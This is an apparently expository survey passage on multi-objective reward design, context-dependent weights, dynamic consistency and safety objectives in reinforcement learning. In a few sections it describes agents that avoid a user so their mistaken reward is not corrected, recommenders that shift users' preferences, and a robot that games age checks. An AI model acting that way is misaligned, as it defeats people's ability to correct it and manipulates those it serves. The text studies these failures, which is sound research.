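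A designer could write R as one long formula, a table of weights for each context, or a separate reward for each environment. An algorithm can treat these as equivalent, but people may make more mistakes with one than with another, and we don't yet know which form they can write correctly. Many of the experts in Booth's study wrote faulty rewards, even though the state already included hunger and thirst.

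### How many weights are there to set?

Combining five metrics into one reward takes five weights. Multiplying all five by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the designer only has to choose four ratios. With separate weights for each of four contexts, the designer has to choose 4 × 4 = 16 ratios.

Sixteen numbers are enough if every run stays in one context and the agent can't choose which. If a run passes through several contexts, the agent must also weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. That requires three more numbers, the exchange rates between the first context and each of the others, for a total of 19. Treating each metric as a separate metric in each context gives the same total, since 5 × 4 = 20 weights have 19 free ratios. In general, m metrics and k contexts need k(m − 1) numbers without comparisons between contexts and km − 1 with them.

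The extra numbers are easy to overlook because they follow automatically from the convention that weights sum to 1. Suppose one point of speed is a minute saved and one point of safety is a near miss avoided.

| Convention | School: speed | School: safety | Motorway: speed | Motorway: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A minute counts the same everywhere | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |

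In the first row, a minute on the motorway is worth six minutes near the school. The vehicle would therefore take a five-minute delay outside the school to save one minute on the motorway, and the parcel would arrive four minutes later. The weights in the second row prevent this trade and keep the same ratio of speed to safety in each place, but a near miss outside the school now counts 13.5 times as much as one on the motorway, up from 2.25. The weights don't determine which of these comparisons is right, so the designer has to decide.

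Rustagi and colleagues avoid numerical weights by having the designer rank the objectives in each context and then rank the contexts. The ranking of contexts replaces the exchange rates, since it determines which context's policy is overridden when two conflict.

### Writing one reward per environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. An algorithm then uses all of these rewards to infer a common reward with a single set of weights.

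It assumes that each written reward produces good behaviour in its own environment. If the common weights are θ, the probability that the designer writes the reward θ̃ᵢ for environment i is proportional to

exp(β × R(ξᵢ; θ))

Here ξᵢ is the best run in environment i according to the written reward, R(ξᵢ; θ) is that run's return under the common weights, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The algorithm combines these probabilities across environments using Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for every possible θ. The robot then plans with the average θ.

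Suppose the vehicle behaves well in one environment if the ratio of safety's weight to speed's is at least 1.5, and in another if the ratio is at most 4. The designer chooses 10 for the first environment and 1 for the second. Each ratio works in its own environment, but their average, 5.5, fails in the second. The algorithm uses the behaviour each reward produces, and any ratio from 1.5 to 4 is consistent with both behaviours.

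If the first environment needed a ratio of at least 4 and the second needed one of at most 1.5, no single ratio would work for both. The designer would then have to split the safety objective by context, and the algorithm could infer a weight for each part.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online. Thirty set the weights for a grid world with five kinds of terrain, and 60 set the weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Each person designed rewards for each environment separately and for all environments together. Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the return lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

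The algorithm could explain part of this advantage, since it also corrects for mistakes in the written rewards. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of inference to the jointly designed rewards. This improved their results, but the separately designed rewards still led to significantly less regret.

In further grid-world tests, the method clearly outperformed joint design when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and did about as well when each contained two or all five. With two terrains the trade-off is trivial, and with five the designer has to think about everything at once anyway. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

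The main limitation of these studies is that participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it. The studies are good evidence that people tune weights better when they work on one environment at a time. They don't show that working this way also helps people decide what the robot should do, which is part of the argument for context-dependent weights.

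### Treating a written reward as evidence

The formula for combining rewards comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which used it for contexts the designer hadn't thought of. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

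In the places where Alice tested the robot, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her reward is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass but no evidence about lava. Inverse reward design calculates how probable each possible true reward is, given the reward she wrote and the environment she wrote it for, which makes the weights on dirt and grass fairly certain but leaves the weight on lava very uncertain.

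The robot must also plan cautiously. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava tile, and the detour takes eight steps. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely.

| Path | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

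A robot that takes Alice's reward literally uses a weight of 0 and drives through the lava. A robot that plans with the average, as in the divide-and-conquer method, does the same. Only a robot that plans for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, takes the detour.

In tests on simulated maps where 5% of the tiles were lava, robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and received only a list of 50 numbers for each tile. All methods did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

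The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unknown tile were a pot of gold, the table would be the same and the robot would still take the detour. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. No human designers took part in these tests, so the results don't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make.

### What followed from the two methods

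Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to do better if it could ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer choose between candidate reward functions. This approach did substantially better than the original method in test environments.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments. After each version of the reward, it looks for the environment where it expects to learn the most about the true weights from the designer's next answer. The current reward tends to fail in these environments. The designer can revise the reward for all the environments so far or write one for the new environment alone, as in divide-and-conquer design. In a simplified driving task, the method found harder test cases and improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly.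 The method can only propose situations that a simulator can produce, so it would have helped Alice only if her simulator included lava.

More recent work automates the search for a reward. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding a reward that trains a policy to score highest at following an instruction, given as, for example, text or video. The designer no longer writes weights, but the score has to reflect correctly whether the behaviour fits the instruction. If the desired trade-off depends on the context, the instruction or the scoring rule has to include that dependence.

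### Agents that accept new weights during use

An agent also needs a way to respond when its weights change. Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli studied this problem in small environments in 2005. Their agent stored the policies it had learned. Whenever the weights changed, it continued learning from the stored policy that scored best under the new weights.

Abels and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks. In their test problem, Minecart, an agent drives to mines, collects two kinds of ore and sells them at its base. The reward vector records the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights are their prices. The best policy changes with the prices. When fuel is very expensive, for example, the agent should stay at the base.

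Their network takes the current weights as an input and estimates a separate return for each objective. It learns from each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set, so that it doesn't forget what it learned before. The agent also learns from a varied collection of past episodes, as did every method in the table. The table shows the average regret per episode in Minecart over ten runs (lower is better).

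| Method | Rare, large changes | Continual changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network without the weights as input | 0.285 | 0.430 |
| Several stored networks | 0.191 | 0.746 |
| Weights as input, one combined estimate | 0.308 | 0.430 |
| Weights as input, one estimate per objective, trained on random earlier weights | 0.220 | 0.287 |
| The same, trained on current and earlier weights | 0.180 | 0.219 |

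Storing separate networks worked well when the weights changed rarely, but when they changed continually there was too little time to train each network. The third and fourth rows compare scalar and vector rewards. Both methods receive the weights and choose earlier weight sets at random, but the one that estimates each objective separately has about 30% less regret. This supports the claim by Vamplew and colleagues that an agent adapts faster if it learns about each objective separately. Scalar rewards may therefore be at a practical disadvantage when weights change, even though R can represent the same goal.

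The network from Abels and colleagues uses weighted sums and handles weights that change during use, so *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) is too sweeping when it states that weighted sums and Pareto methods "break when preference weights shift online". The paper also raises the problem of inferring the new weights from a few corrections by the people involved, which this network doesn't solve.

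Other systems learn to set the weights themselves. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller sets each agent's weights at every step according to that agent's situation. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues use a similar design for a four-legged robot that carries loose boxes over slopes and steps. They first trained a walking policy for all weightings of movement against keeping the boxes stable, then trained a second network that updates the weights every 0.08 seconds. In one run, the weight on stability was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 going uphill and 0.9 going down.

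On the real robot, this system succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, compared with 54 of 80 for a policy trained on one reward with fixed weights. But the two also differ in other ways, and this system's walking policy was trained with twice the computing resources. A better test is to run the same walking policy with fixed weights. In simulation, that policy succeeded 69.9% of the time with changing weights and 73.8% with the best fixed weights for each terrain and load, chosen after the fact. This supports using different weights in different conditions, but it doesn't show that changing them within a run helps. The main benefit of changing weights was that nobody had to search for the best ones in each condition.

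The network that sets the weights was trained on one scalar reward that combines tracking the commanded speed with keeping the boxes stable. The system therefore uses context-dependent weights to optimize a single fixed objective.

An agent can also respond to new weights in the wrong direction. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 30 weight sets in each of three games and measured the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the return on it. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In Tetris, it was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives. In Snake, it was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so raising the second objective's weight tended to lower its return.

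An exact maximiser wouldn't do this, because raising one weight while the others keep their ratios can't lower the return on that objective. The negative result therefore suggests that the agent hadn't learned the task properly. Standard measures missed the problem, and in Snake an agent that didn't receive the weights had a higher hypervolume. When the researchers changed the weights during a game of Tetris, the agent switched to the new priorities after a short delay.

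### Boundaries, misread contexts and surprises

An agent can get stuck at the boundary between two contexts. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy for normal areas is to take a shortcut through a zone with slippery tiles, while its policy for that zone is to leave by the nearest exit. The robot enters, turns back and enters again. Rustagi and colleagues observed such loops when they planned for each context as if it covered the whole map and then joined the policies together. They fix this by keeping the policies for the most important contexts and recalculating the others until the robot can reach its goal from everywhere.

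| Simulated task | Conflicts before repair | Goal reached before repair | Goal reached after repair | Goal reached with inferred contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling | 19.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse | 34.2% | 83% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 6.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

The loops come from planning for each context separately. An agent that maximises R over the whole map takes the boundary into account and would go in circles only if that earned the highest return. Namura and colleagues reduced abrupt changes by penalising large differences between successive weights. They relaxed the penalty when the robot's commands or posture changed quickly, so that the weights could still respond. Switching weights can cause other losses, and an agent may gain by altering the context, as the next section explains.

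In the last column, the agent has to work out the context for itself. The algorithm compared ten simulated expert runs with the policy for each context and assigned each state to the context that fitted best. Even with the repair, the taxi reached its goal only 62.8% of the time, because a wrong context gave it both the wrong priorities and the wrong rewards.

How much misreading an operator can tolerate depends on how the weights in one context are scaled relative to those in the other. Suppose half of the delivery vehicle's trips are near schools and half on motorways, and the vehicle sometimes mistakes a school for a motorway and runs A there. The operator could instead run C everywhere, which is safe but slow. With weights that sum to 1, each mistake loses 8 points and each slow motorway trip loses 2, so context-dependent weights are better as long as the vehicle misreads fewer than 25%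 of the schools. If a minute counts the same everywhere, a mistake loses 80 points and a slow trip 3.3, and the limit drops to about 4%.

The agent may also meet a context the designer didn't list. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and production. An agent that keeps its objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty could recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off, then refer the decision to a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, there may be no time for either. The system then has to act at once and report what it did, so that people can review the decision.

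## Can an agent with changing weights act consistently?

An agent with changing weights can act consistently if one rule, set in advance, determines how the weights change and the agent uses that rule to plan. If it makes each decision using only its current weights, it may undo what it did earlier.

### A loss in two steps

Suppose an agent's weights are (3, 1) at the first step and (1, 3) at the second, and someone offers it a trade at each step.

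| Step | Weights | Change in the two metrics | Gain by the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (+1, −2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (−2, +1) | −2 + 3 = 1 |

The agent accepts both trades and ends up one unit lower on each metric. An agent with fixed positive weights would never accept both, because it accepts the first trade only if the first weight is more than twice the second, and the second trade only if the second weight is more than twice the first.

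If the weights and the offers keep alternating, the agent loses another unit of each metric every round. Philosophers call this a money pump. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Alex has circular preferences among three computers. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dollar each time he trades for one he prefers. After three trades he has his original computer back and is three dollars poorer. The agent with changing weights doesn't have circular preferences at any one time, but it can lose in the same way.

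Whether the two trades are a mistake depends on what the metrics measure. If they count two kinds of spare parts in a warehouse, only the final totals matter, and the trades are a mistake because they leave the agent with one fewer of each. But suppose the metrics measure warmth and quiet in a house with a noisy heat pump. The residents care three times as much about warmth as about quiet by day, and three times as much about quiet as about warmth at night. Running the pump harder by day and more gently at night loses one unit of each in total, but the residents are better off because they get warmth and quiet when they most want them.

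The context-weighted reward R from the previous section gives the two trades a total of +2 in both cases. This total is correct for the house but not for the warehouse, and no learning algorithm can fix that error.

Looking ahead doesn't always prevent the loss. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, reviews several ways in which a person whose preferences will change might choose, and they give different answers here:

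- A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and takes them as given. If the second offer will come whatever happens, the agent knows that it will accept. By its first weights, accepting both trades is worth −4 and accepting only the second is worth −5, so it still accepts the first.
- An agent that can bind itself in advance could block the second trade, perhaps at a price.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan by its first weights and sticks to it. It accepts the first trade and refuses the second, which is worth +1 by the first weights but −5 by the second.
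- An agent that averages its earlier and later weights uses (2, 2). Each trade then loses 2, so it refuses both.

Under either set of weights, refusing both trades is worth 0 and accepting both is worth −4, so the earlier and later agents do better with averaging than with foresight alone. Pettigrew favours such a weighted average for people, but averaging doesn't settle how much each past, present or future self should count.

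An agent without weights can also trade its way to a worse outcome. If it refuses only dominated options, it may trade (0, 0) for (1, −2), because neither dominates the other. It may then trade (1, −2) for (−1, −1) for the same reason. But (0, 0), where it started, dominates (−1, −1).

### Objectives with different discount factors

Weights can also change without anyone intending it. Most multi-objective models, including the one Mertens and colleagues use, have a single discount factor for all objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can happen when the factors differ.

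His agent chooses between work and play at every step, here called a day. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights, which gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |
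| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

On the first day, play is worth 0.5 today and 0.25 tomorrow, while work is worth 0.3 today and 0.27 tomorrow. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day, the agent again values play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it decides to play one more day. It postpones work forever and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

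The agent lacks dynamic consistency, which requires it to rank the plans that could follow an action in the same order before and after taking that action. Pitis asks whether any way of combining objectives guarantees this, and sets four axioms:

1. The combined preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility.
2. It is dynamically consistent.
3. If two prospects are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.
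4. The method works for any set of objectives that each satisfy the first two axioms, and every objective can affect the result.

He proves that no combined preference satisfies all four, provided that there are at least three policies and none is a mixture of the other two. The difficulty is that the objectives may have different discount factors. Harsanyi's theorem, which follows from the first and third axioms, makes the combined value a weighted sum with fixed weights. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be tomorrow's differences between them on the two objectives. Today's difference is the left side of this equation, and dynamic consistency requires it to equal the right side for some overall discount factor γ:

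w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If the plans differ only on the first objective, D₂ is 0 and γ must equal γ₁. If they differ only on the second, γ must equal γ₂. Both can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent updates the weight on objective i:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ / γ

With γ set to 1, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first day, and the weight on work falls from 1 to 0.9. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. In this example, the agent acts consistently because its weights change, and it would depart from its plan if they were reset to the same values every day.

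The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective instead of its whole history. The theorem doesn't determine the value of γ, which doesn't affect the ratio between the weights. Pitis regards the choice of γ as a normative question that later research shouldn't settle just by finding a value that works.

The same reversals can occur with one objective. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that preferences can change over time under any discounting that isn't exponential. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then levels off, is a common model of human impatience.

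*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared two agents on 50 Atari video games. Both used the same hyperbolic discounting, but only one planned consistently. The consistent agent scored 39.89% higher on average, with a median improvement of 18.14%, so a minority of games account for much of the average. Giving the inconsistent agent a clock didn't eliminate the difference. Each result averages three training runs. The agents had only one objective, so the experiment doesn't show how much inconsistency would lower scores with several.

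Pitis doesn't recommend complete consistency. If the agent always carries out the plan it made on the first day, the preferences of that day decide everything afterwards, even if people's preferences have since changed. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which pulls the updated weight part of the way back towards the weight people would now choose:

new wᵢ = η × (old wᵢ × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × present wᵢ

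Here η (eta) is a number from 0 to 1. In his example, the agent's taste shifts over ten days from ordinary play to occasional play, which is worth having only after a long break.

| η | Best behaviour | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
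| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the loss measured by the first day's preferences is only 0.002, and the agent still ends up acting on its later preferences. The loss is this small because the first day's preferences heavily discount anything more than 50 days away.

### Moving to a context with generous weights

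Even a perfectly consistent agent can exploit its weights. If its actions affect the context that sets them, it may earn more reward by changing the context than by doing well in the present one.

Suppose policies A and C earn the delivery vehicle their usual scores every minute. On the motorway, where speed has a weight of 0.6, its best policy is A, which earns 6 points a minute. Outside a school, where safety has a weight of 0.9, it can earn 9 points a minute by driving slowly under C. If it has ten minutes to fill and loses 5 points by detouring to a school, it will drive there and circle the school, because that earns 90 − 5 = 85 points, compared with 60 for staying on the motorway.

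Although both weight sets sum to 1, the school's weights are more lopsided, so a vehicle that can do very well on one objective can earn more there. The designer could subtract the best available score in each context, 6 and 9 points a minute here. Staying would then earn 0 and the detour −5. However, the designer would have to know those best scores, and the subtraction would also remove any good reason to prefer one context. For instance, a vehicle should avoid schools if near misses there are more harmful.

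*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example where the agent creates the context itself. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake.

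Suppose a guest looks too young and so has a two-thirds probability of being underage. Refusing a wristband earns the robot 0 on average. Asking for identification earns −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. Handing over a wristband earns about 0.99, because the robot can almost certainly sell a drink later. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

One of their remedies replaces the real wristband in the drinks reward with the one the guest would have received if the robot had checked everybody's identification. Serving the young-looking guest is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, whether or not the robot hands over a wristband. This remedy needs a good model of what would have happened, and people can no longer control the robot by giving or removing real wristbands. Another remedy counts drinks only for guests whose identification a human has checked, which requires checks that the robot can't influence.

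### When the context is a person's state of mind

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to systems that can change what their users want. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one a recommender system shows him has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one has a reward of +100. After three, the total is +100. A system that maximises total reward, scoring each step by what Bob wants at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

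Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which what a person wants can change once and cannot change back. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Planning less far ahead prevents some of this influence but encourages other kinds. Clickbait pays immediately, and its cost in lost trust comes later, so a short-sighted system would use it where a far-sighted one would not. Adding Bob's state of mind to the system's state doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide which version of Bob should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including these five:

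| Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Rewards the system for making him easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Can lock in his first views, even if he would have good reason to change them |
| Bob's, as his views would have developed without the system | The system can't help him to improve on that development |
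| Every possible version of Bob must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left, as it is in this example |

They conclude that all eight either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

### Judging the future by today's weights

An agent could also evaluate its whole plan with its current weights. Under the motorway weights, policy C is worth only 4 points a minute, so ten minutes outside the school are worth 40 − 5 = 35. That is less than 60, so the vehicle stays on the motorway.

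*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the result depends on whether the agent also foresees how its behaviour will change. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. An agent that foresees the effect of the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because its current reward function gives collecting diamonds a low value. An agent that ignores the coming change doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. But it may first carry rocks into the goal area and later have to carry them out.

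In this example, the agent that protects its consistency also resists correction. A designer who expects to revise the weights may reasonably prefer the agent that wastes some effort on rocks. Similarly, a delivery vehicle that foresees changes in its reward weights might take a longer route to avoid a school where it would have to slow down.

In a third design, the agent treats the true reward as fixed but unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. It visits the user as soon as it can because the information helps it, and it has no reason to deliberately undo its own work. The design works only if the agent correctly judges which sources of correction to trust.

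### People with different beliefs

An agent's weights may have to change when the people it serves disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

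If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both therefore prefer this plan to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving her the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to him scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the colour. The robot gives the cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. Critch and Russell also check the ties at 1/3 and 2/3, and find that at least one person always expects less than 27.

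They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each person's own beliefs, exactly when the agent weights each person as follows for some set of starting weights:

current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the agent has observed

The agent must also use each person's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit that person. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the cake then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If people share the same beliefs, their weights all shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum is enough.

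These changing weights are consistent with the plan that Alice and Bob approved at the start. But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the odds. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, their expected utilities total 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they split the cake. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from the bet. Pitis similarly objects that such bargains are wasteful when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to reconcile their beliefs first. Critch and Russell assume that the two already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The loser must also be willing to honour the agreement once everyone has seen the cake.

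### What fixed weights leave out

The case for fixed weights is that they prevent the two-step loss and give the agent nothing to gain by changing its context. The case against them is that they do so by ignoring real differences between contexts. In the house with the heat pump, fixed weights of (2, 2) reject both adjustments, and the residents lose 2 points of comfort a day. With fixed weights, the delivery vehicle follows the same policy outside a school as on an empty motorway.

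This is a good objection to fixed weights on the overall totals, but not to consistency. If the designer splits the metrics by context, as in the previous section, the agent can behave differently in each context and still follow one consistent plan. The designer also has to check that the agent can't gain by moving between contexts.

That solution works less well when people's values themselves change. Pettigrew describes someone deciding whether to adopt a child. They now prefer their life with friends and voluntary work, but they know they would come to prefer being a parent if they adopted. Fixing the present weights favours the present self, while using the later weights favours a self that will exist only if they adopt.

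An operator can face a milder version of this problem. If residents start to care more about noise after a delivery service has run for a year, the operator has good reason to change the vehicle's weights, even though the vehicle may then undo some of what it achieved under the old ones.

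## Are several rewards safer than one?

Several rewards can make an agent safer if one of them measures a harm that a single reward would have missed, or if people use the separate measurements to check and correct the agent. Splitting a reward into parts does neither by itself. The best-known dispute on the subject began in 2021 with a paper about intelligence that barely discussed safety.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

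Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can all arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff its rivals. The game-playing program AlphaZero received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. From these rewards, it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might study tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

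*Reward is enough* argues that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs that change over time and different attitudes to risk, and that it can come from human feedback when nobody can write the goal down. The paper treats multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had put it more bluntly after a talk in 2015: "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

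Those three had given the talk, and they helped write a reply to Silver and colleagues. They reverse the claim about generality, arguing that vector rewards are more general because a scalar reward is a vector reward with one component. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine that has to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource.

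The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Silver and colleagues argue that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. If they are right, a harmful reward can produce a highly capable agent as easily as a good reward can, which is what worries Vamplew and colleagues. The dispute about safety is therefore about what a designer should add to a simple reward, such as one for collecting pebbles, and whether to keep that addition as a separate reward.

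### A separate objective for side effects

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argued that ethical, legal and safety rules all require an agent to weigh several factors that may conflict. The most direct way to apply this is to give the agent a safety objective in addition to its main one.

A designer can't list everything that might go wrong. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Knocking things over is bad in most tasks, so the paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general. This impact penalty also covers harms that the designer didn't think to list.

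Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, made impact one component of a vector reward. At each step, the agent loses points for moving the environment away from its starting state and regains them for moving it back, so opening a door and then closing it costs nothing overall. The researchers judged the agents by a hidden performance score that the agents never received. Their tasks took place on small grids:

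- Carry two bottles to a destination. Carrying both at once is faster but risks dropping one, and in one version of the task a dropped bottle breaks.
- Reach a goal that lies behind a box. The quickest way is to push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- Reach a goal through two doors. The agent should close them behind it, although leaving them open is faster.

The agents used thresholded priorities, first reaching an acceptable level of impact and then maximising the main reward. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, prefer a rule that never stops counting either objective. They call it soft maximin, because it gives most attention to whichever objective is doing worst. The version that worked best transforms each value x as follows and adds up the results:

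u(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x is 0 or below

A gain of 3 on one objective then adds 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19. For the delivery vehicle, policy B scores highest at 3.2, while A and C each score 2.4.

Smith and colleagues compared this rule with thresholded priorities and a plain sum on the same grids, repeating each test 100 times. The table shows the hidden score after 5,000 training episodes.

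| Task | Thresholded priorities | Soft maximin | Sum, equal weights | Sum, impact weighted 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Box | 40.0 | 4.4 | −4.0 | 40.0 |
| Doors | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |

The results in the last column undermine the case for non-linear rules, which looks good from the first three columns alone. They come from a test in which Smith and colleagues changed the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the impact reward by 100 before adding is the same as giving it a weight of 100, and with that weight an ordinary sum does as well as the best rule on all four tasks. Dividing the main reward by 100 instead gives the same ratio and nearly identical scores. The agents with equal weights failed because impact counted for too little, so one scalar reward with a larger weight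 on impact would have been enough.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that for some problems it was much harder to find a safe policy by tuning a single-objective agent. That may well be true when the designer has no idea what the right weight is. For instance, a weight of 10 solved the doors task but not the box task. But thresholds need tuning too. When Smith and colleagues divided the impact reward by 100 without changing the threshold, the thresholded agent's score fell from 43 to 25 on the doors task and from 40 to −4 on the box task.

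Soft maximin had a clearer advantage during training in the breakable-bottles task, averaging 6.5 over the training episodes, compared with 1.8 for thresholded priorities. Early on, the thresholded agent's random exploratory moves made every way of finishing the task look too risky, so it sometimes stopped making progress. Performance during training matters for an agent that learns in the real world, where its mistakes do damage. In the task with the box, however, soft maximin did worse, averaging −10.3 compared with 10.8 for thresholded priorities.

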